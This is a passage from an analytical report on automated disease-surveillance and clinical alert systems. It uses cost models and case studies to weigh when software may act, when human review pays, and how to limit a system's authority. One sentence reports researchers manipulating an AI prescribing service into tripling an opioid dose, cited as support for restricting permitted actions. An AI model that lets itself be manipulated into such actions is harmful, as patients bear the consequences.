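If the text only advised Anna to isolate, the ministry could argue that the text had no legal or similarly significant effect. That argument would be weaker if her employer barred recipients from coming to work. The NHS COVID-19 app avoided much of this problem because the health service did not know who had received a notice.

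The ministry might instead ask an official to approve each order. At its peak in the summer of 2020, Israel's phone tracking found about 6,400 people a day. Fourteen clerks working eight-hour shifts could have spent one minute on each. But if they saw only the phone match, they could not have known whether a wall or floor separated the two people. Their approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement under UK law, and it would have prevented few wrong orders.

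### Green's objection to human-oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and identifies two flaws. First, people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies can then legitimise faulty or controversial software, because a government can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the software is fit for use. The reviewer may also take the blame for a mistake that the agency or the developer should have prevented.

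Workload is part of the problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review and little time. The clerks who approve Anna's order would be in that position.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval. For Anna's order, the ministry would have to test whether its clerks could recognise wrong matches. If they could not, adding more clerks would not be an acceptable solution.

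One possible reply is that review can work when the reviewer has information the software lacks. The Denver officials who dismissed the BioWatch alarm ordered further tests, and a nurse can examine a patient. Green's first claim is most convincing for reviewers who see only the software's output, and less so for outbreak analysts, who can call a local clinic.

Defenders of oversight rules can also point out that, besides catching errors, a reviewer gives people who receive isolation orders something else they may need, which is someone who can listen to their explanation and cancel the order. In Israel, officials who heard objections cancelled at least a third of all orders. That shows the value of an appeal, but it also supports Green, because the ministry kept using the tool while its officials corrected a very large number of mistakes.

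Green's alternative also has a weakness, because institutions can approve a system as routinely as individual reviewers do. Israel's phone tracking required repeated approvals, but they did little to limit it.

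## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to limit a system's powers

Most of the legal rules depend on whether a person takes part in a decision. The systems also differ in how often they are wrong and how serious their mistakes are, and these differences matter at least as much. The table gives the most informative error figure available for each system.

| System | Detection method | Best error figure | Level of authority | Who could stop it | Harm of a false alarm | Harm of a miss or delay |
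|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English syndromic surveillance | Compares daily counts with a forecast | 1 in 1,089 assessed alarms became an Alert | Flags or ranks | Analysts and consultants | Wasted staff time | Late response to an outbreak |
| Delphi | Ranks data points by how surprising they are | No measure of missed events | Flags or ranks | Reviewers | Wasted staff time | Unread outbreak in a small region |
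| BioWatch | Tests air filters for DNA | 0 of 149 alarms had a link to an attack | Flags or ranks | Local officials and DHS | Evacuation, needless antibiotics | Late treatment for thousands |
| GPHIN | Scores news articles | Unknown for discarded articles | Publishes or discards articles alone; people send alerts | Analysts, later a vice-president, for alerts | A correction, possible damage to trade | Late warning to other countries |
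| BEACON | Drafts reports from news with a language model | About 1 in 10 "relevant" labels wrong, in tests of other models | Recommends | Editors | A false report | An outbreak without a draft |
| Revised Epic Sepsis Model | Calculates risk from patient records | 13% to 26% of flagged visits had sepsis | Flags or ranks | Nurses and doctors | A bedside check, sometimes needless drugs | Late treatment, death |
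| Israel's phone tracking | Matches phone locations | 3.5% of contacts later tested positive | Close to acting alone | The recipient, after the order | Up to 14 days at home | Further infections |

The error figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems by accuracy. Still, the systems were clearly not given authority according to their accuracy. Phone tracking had the most power over people, although fewer than one contact in 25 was infected and officials cancelled at least a third of the orders. Hospitals have measured their alarms far more thoroughly, yet the alarms are allowed to do little more than interrupt a nurse. The urgency of the epidemic and Israel's shortage of interviewers probably explain the difference.

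In most of the systems, software had more freedom to dismiss information than to act on it, even though the last two columns show that a miss is usually worse than a false alarm.

Human review worked best where the reviewer had information that the software lacked, as the Denver officials did after further tests. In Canada, review was more of an obstacle because the managers with the veto knew less about the reports than the analysts did. Two other cases fit the five-level scale badly. The NHS app only gave advice, but a surge of notices still left employers short of staff. In Zhengzhou, officials misused a system that carried out their instructions correctly.

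### When an alarm justifies action

Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Acting on a non-event costs F, and failing to act on a real event costs M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, because acting is a mistake only when nothing is wrong. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

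The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, derive a more general version for epidemics, in which correct choices also have costs. F is then the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of rightly doing nothing, and M is the cost of a missed action minus the cost of rightly acting. Doctors have had an equivalent formula for decades, which compares the harm of treating a healthy patient with the benefit of treating a sick one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*).

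The same alarm can justify one action but not another, because each action has its own F and M. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* suggests that a department might open an investigation when the odds of an outbreak exceed a threshold such as 1 to 100 or 1 to 1. A vaccination campaign would need its own threshold, depending on what the campaign would cost if the alarm were false.

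*Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* estimates that detecting an anthrax attack on the eighth day instead of the ninth would save several billion dollars. If failing to act cost $5 billion and distributing antibiotics needlessly cost $50 million, distribution would be justified once the chance of an attack exceeded 1%. BioWatch's 149 alarms without an attack show only that the share of real ones is probably below 2%, so they can't prove that officials were right to hold back the medicine. A better argument for waiting is that further tests cost very little by comparison and could settle the question within hours.

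The formula needs care with sepsis. The usual research definition includes organ dysfunction, which is also what doctors hope to prevent with early antibiotics. A hospital that used organ damage both to estimate the probability of sepsis and to price a missed case would count it twice. For problems of this kind (their own example is blood clots), Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend a different threshold:

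treat if the risk of the bad outcome without treatment > harm of treatment ÷ share of the risk that treatment removes

If antibiotics seriously harmed 1% of patients and cut the risk of organ failure by a quarter, a doctor would treat when the untreated risk exceeded 4%. This assumes the two harms are equally bad.

Even an accurate detector may not change a health department's decisions. *A binary prototype for time-series surveillance and intervention* (Olejarz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that surveillance is worthwhile only when the cost of acting is neither very low nor very high. Suppose a mosquito-borne virus is spreading in 10% of weeks, and a detector catches 90% of those weeks but also signals in 10% of the quiet ones. The chance of an outbreak is then 50% after a signal and 1.2% without one. If acting is so costly that a department requires a 60% chance of an outbreak,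 it would never act on the signal. If the cost is so low that a 1% chance is enough, it would tell people to use insect repellent every week. The detector is useful only to departments whose threshold for acting is between 1.2% and 50%. The model assumes that the action doesn't alter the outbreak, so it suits advice about repellent better than a lockdown.

### When human review is worth having

A reviewer costs money, takes time and makes mistakes, so a department has to compare review with the alternatives. Let *C* be the cost of a review and *D* the harm the delay causes when the event is real. The reviewer rejects a share *m* of real alarms and approves a share *a* of false ones.

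expected cost with review = C + p × [m × M + (1 − m) × D] + (1 − p) × a × F

Review is worth having if this cost is lower than both the cost of acting at once and the cost of doing nothing. The table gives two examples with invented costs. In the first, software detects a cluster of diarrhoea and requests more laboratory tests, and the reviewer is an epidemiologist who studies the cluster. In the second, software detects that someone's phone was near an infected person's phone and orders the first phone's owner (the contact) to stay at home. The reviewer is a tracer who phones the contact, and an alarm counts as real if the contact is infected.

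| | Request for more tests | Quarantine order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is real (p) | 8% | 20% |
| Cost of acting on a non-event (F) | $200 | $2,000 |
| Cost of failing to act on a real event (M) | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of a review (C) | $100 | $20 |
| Cost of delay (D) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Real alarms the reviewer rejects (m) | 10% | 10% |
| False alarms the reviewer approves (a) | 20% | 40% |
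| Threshold for action without review | 1% | 17% |
| Expected cost of doing nothing | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | $184 | $1,600 |
| Expected cost of reviewing first | $369 | $1,040 |

The software should send the test request without waiting for an epidemiologist to review it. A false alarm wastes $200, so even a reviewer who never made a mistake would save only $4 per alarm after the cost of the review and the delay. For the quarantine order, the phone call saves $560 per match.

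At these costs, an automatic isolation order would pass the threshold for contacts like those Israel's interviewers found, about 24% of whom were infected, but not for contacts like those found by phone tracking, of whom 3.5% were. The order for phone-tracked contacts would be justified only if missing an infected contact cost about 28 times as much as isolating an uninfected one, or $55,000 in this example. A government might argue for that figure early in an epidemic, when one case can start hundreds of others, but it would have to make the argument openly.

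*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same choice for medical tests. A doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat without further testing when it is above a higher one, and test only in between. GPHIN's classifier already sorts articles this way, and analysts read only the middle band. The two thresholds should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake causes and how good the reviewers are.

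A simpler version suits the facts in a drafted report, such as the number of deaths. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review pays only if:

chance that the item is correct < 1 − error rate after review − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If reviewers leave 5% of items wrong, and doing 100 checks is as bad as letting one error through, checking makes sense when the software is right less than 94% of the time. It may be worth checking the number of deaths but not the name of the newspaper.

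The delay a review adds is easy to underestimate because the data are already late. Suppose infections double every five days, doctors report half of them, and each report takes five days. In Parag and colleagues' basic model, reported cases then reach a given threshold ten days after infections do. A one-day review extends the lag to eleven days. If infections instead halve every five days, underreporting and reporting delay cancel out, so the data are a much better guide to when to lift a measure than to when to start one.

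Sometimes another day of data can replace the reviewer. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* illustrates a rule that raises an alarm only after the probability of an outbreak has stayed above the threshold for a set number of consecutive days. A two-day rule delays the alarm by a day but requires no extra staff in the department.

### What automation bias does to the calculation

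Automation bias raises the share of false alarms that a reviewer approves. If the tracers in the quarantine example approved 75% of wrong orders instead of 40%, their calls would save nothing compared with sending the order at once. If they approved every order, the call and the delay would add $220 to the cost of each match without stopping any wrong orders.

When reviewers are less reliable, more cases also need review to achieve the same result. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how often software agents in businesses must hand a case to a person to reach a required level of reliability. Lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. In 311 of 496 settings, the software could meet the standard only by handing over every case.

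*Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time saved and lost by trusting a draft too much. A reviewer that overrated the software saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the additional errors took up 135 minutes later. The reviewer was itself a language model, and its instructions set how much time an error would take up, so the result illustrates how too much trust can lose time but is only weak evidence about people.

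*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment with human participants. They made less effort when the software gave a confident prediction, yet they generally gave its predictions too little weight. The best policy was to let the software decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. That policy would be risky for closing outbreak alarms. Because few alarms matter, a program can be confident and right more than 99% of the time and still close several of those that do.

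In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected cost of each. This requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each. Health agencies often have estimates of these rates for the software, but they seldom measure them for their own reviewers.

### Matching authority to error and reversibility

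A system's authority should depend on its error rate where it runs. The revised Epic model needed a threshold score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Local testing is expensive, and Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that some hospitals can afford the evaluation and monitoring and others can't. Those that can't should keep the software at a lower level of authority or share the testing with similar hospitals.

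An error rate also applies only to the setting at which it was measured. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* tested detectors on 64 small simulated outbreaks. When the false-alarm rate was cut from about 5% to under 1%, the share of outbreaks detected by the EARS C3 method fell from 97% to 27%. One version of the hidden Markov model, which estimates whether the population has switched from a normal state to an outbreak, still detected 94%, down from 100%. A department that lowers its alarm rate therefore has to measure sensitivity again before it extends the software's authority.

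Reversibility matters because a person can correct some mistakes before they do much damage. Staff can cancel a request for a blood test, but they can't take back the first dose of an antibiotic. Software should be given authority over reversible actions sooner than irreversible ones, even though this will somewhat delay treatment for patients who need antibiotics.

A fixed list of permitted actions limits what an error or an attack can make a system do. The Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) mentions researchers who manipulated an AI prescribing service into tripling an opioid dose. Sepsis software that is permitted only to order a lactate test could not change a dose, even if manipulated. The list may lack a necessary action in an unforeseen emergency, so a named official needs the power to add one quickly and temporarily.

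### Limits on data, numbers and time

Limits on data protect people even when officials want to misuse a system. If a system has no central list of users, as with the NHS app, officials can't single anyone out, but they also can't phone a user to check a notice. Where a system has to identify people, the law can bar other agencies from using its data and require the operator to delete the data after a set period, although deletion removes some information that researchers would have wanted.

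A cap on automated actions limits how many people a bad setting can affect before anyone notices. Israel's tracking found about 6,400 contacts a day at its busiest, far more than its interviewers could have called. If a ministry can check 2,000 matches a day, it could let the software issue 2,000 binding orders a day and send only advice to the other people it matches. The cap would be reached in the worst weeks of an epidemic, when orders may be most useful, so an official should have to decide each day whether to raise it.

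Expiry dates require a new decision, but that decision can become routine, as Israel's repeated renewals did. An expiry date works better if the power ends unless someone shows that it met a numerical target set in advance, such as a minimum share of infected contacts. A useful system could then lapse because parliament is slow or divided. Surveillance data are better at showing that an epidemic is shrinking than that it is growing, so ending a measure automatically is also safer than starting one automatically.

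Approvals need time limits too. GPHIN's alerts almost stopped when each one needed a vice-president's approval. What happens when time runs out should depend on the action. A proposed email to other health agencies could go out if no one responds within half an hour, while an unanswered isolation order should lapse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, adds that the time limit must be longer than a competent reviewer needs. If that is impossible, it recommends setting limits in advance on what the machine may do on its own, because a hurried approval adds little.

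### Checks on the software and its reviewers

Logs and appeals let people correct mistakes that other safeguards missed. Objections led Israel's health ministry to cancel a large share of its orders, and recording the reason for each order would have made it easier to object. Appeals require staff, and they come after the harm has begun. Logs can reveal who met whom, so they also need an expiry date.

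Audits of closed alarms are the only direct way to find out what software has wrongly dismissed. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for the number required:

clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

To show that software wrongly closes fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000, staff would have to check about 3,000 closed alarms without finding a mistake. At 20 a day, this would take about seven months. England's classifier, with 1 wrong closure in 865 by the analysts' standard, would very probably have failed that test. Auditors can find mistakes faster by sampling more of the alarms that the software came close to leaving open, if they correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

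Reviewers also need to be tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting errors, recording reviewers' judgments before showing them the machine's, and comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. If software is wrong in 10% of its orders and reviewers overrule only 1% of them, at least nine in ten mistakes go through. The tests take time away from real cases, and staff may resent them if managers use the results to punish individuals.

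A manual fallback has to work when the software fails. Regular practice without the software is the obvious remedy for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), though it would slow some shifts. In England, such practice would help analysts keep noticing signals that trigger no alarm.

### Review before every action

The AMA, the main professional association of American doctors, told a Senate committee that physicians must take an active part in reviewing and validating AI outputs. The American College of Physicians similarly says doctors should treat an output as one factor in their judgment and never as a substitute for it, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). This position makes sense at the bedside, where a doctor can examine the patient and is responsible for what happens next.

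A requirement for human review is much harder to apply to surveillance. Software in England checks more than 12,000 counts a day, and leaving a count unflagged is also a decision. Analysts who had to review every decision would have to read all the data, so the software would save them no work. But if the requirement covered only visible actions, the software could still discard reports that nobody had seen.

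CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* reports on a September 2026 essay in the *American Journal of Public Health* by two physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten. They argue that industry-driven AI in its current state cannot be ethically or responsibly introduced into public health systems. They accept that AI could detect disease earlier and help understaffed agencies, but they object that agencies are adopting tools haphazardly, without adequate vetting, and that historical data can carry past discrimination into new decisions. Adirim calls the fundamental problem "structural rather than technical".

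Their recommendations, according to APHA's *AJPH Highlights the Need for Stronger Governance for Ethical Implementation* (2026), include:

- an assessment of each system's effects on equity
- continuous monitoring for bias
- validation by local communities
- protection of communities' control over their data
- national standards for transparency and equity testing
- human oversight in major decisions

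The word "major" allows software to make minor decisions, but the publisher's summary does not define the boundary between the two. An action could reasonably count as major if it is compulsory or hard to undo.

Sepsis alarms' errors differed sharply between old and young patients, which is good evidence that systems should be validated for each population. But if a detector's true sensitivity is 80%, confirming that to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 60 real cases from each group. A small rural community might not have that many cases of a disease in a decade.

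### Authority that grows with evidence

The second position would give software more authority as it proves reliable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people: approving each decision, monitoring and intervening in exceptions, and setting objectives while reviewing overall results. It recommends combining them according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that is high-value or affects vulnerable people. Officials in the third role see only overall results, so they learn late about harm to individuals.

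In the Los Angeles Times article, an emergency physician who has joined an AI company argues for letting AI handle simple care, such as birth control refills, under proper safety standards. The physician points out that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care. The physician has a financial interest in the argument, but the point also applies to surveillance. A district without an epidemiologist may benefit from an imperfect automatic warning that a well-staffed city wouldn't need.

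This position fits the calculations above better than universal review does. Its main difficulty is that the evidence may never arrive for rare events. Testing the Gen-3 machines to the required standard would have taken more than 33 years, and the English archive contained no new diseases. It must also be possible to reduce a system's authority. For example, a hospital could let software order lactate tests while at least 15% of its alarms are real, and withdraw that authority automatically if the share falls below 10% for a month. Without such a rule, drift could leave the software with powers it was given under conditions that no longer exist.

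### Powers that software should never have

Some American states have started to reserve certain health care decisions for people. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that eight states passed laws that year limiting insurers' use of software alone to deny or reduce coverage. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed person to provide therapy.

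Such bans can be justified even when the error rate is low. The action rule adds F and M as if both fell on the same person, but an uninfected contact who stays at home bears the burden while others benefit. Someone who loses two weeks' wages for the sake of strangers has a fair claim to have a person consider the case first. A ban is also easier to enforce than a threshold, because an agency can adjust its estimates of F and M until the software meets the threshold.

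A ban on automatic decisions can lead to deaths when minutes matter. For example, an implanted defibrillator would be useless if it had to wait for approval. This objection is weaker for quarantine, because a ministry can send advice at once and have a person decide on the order within a day. Compulsory confinement, fines and exclusion from public places are therefore the strongest candidates for a permanent ban.
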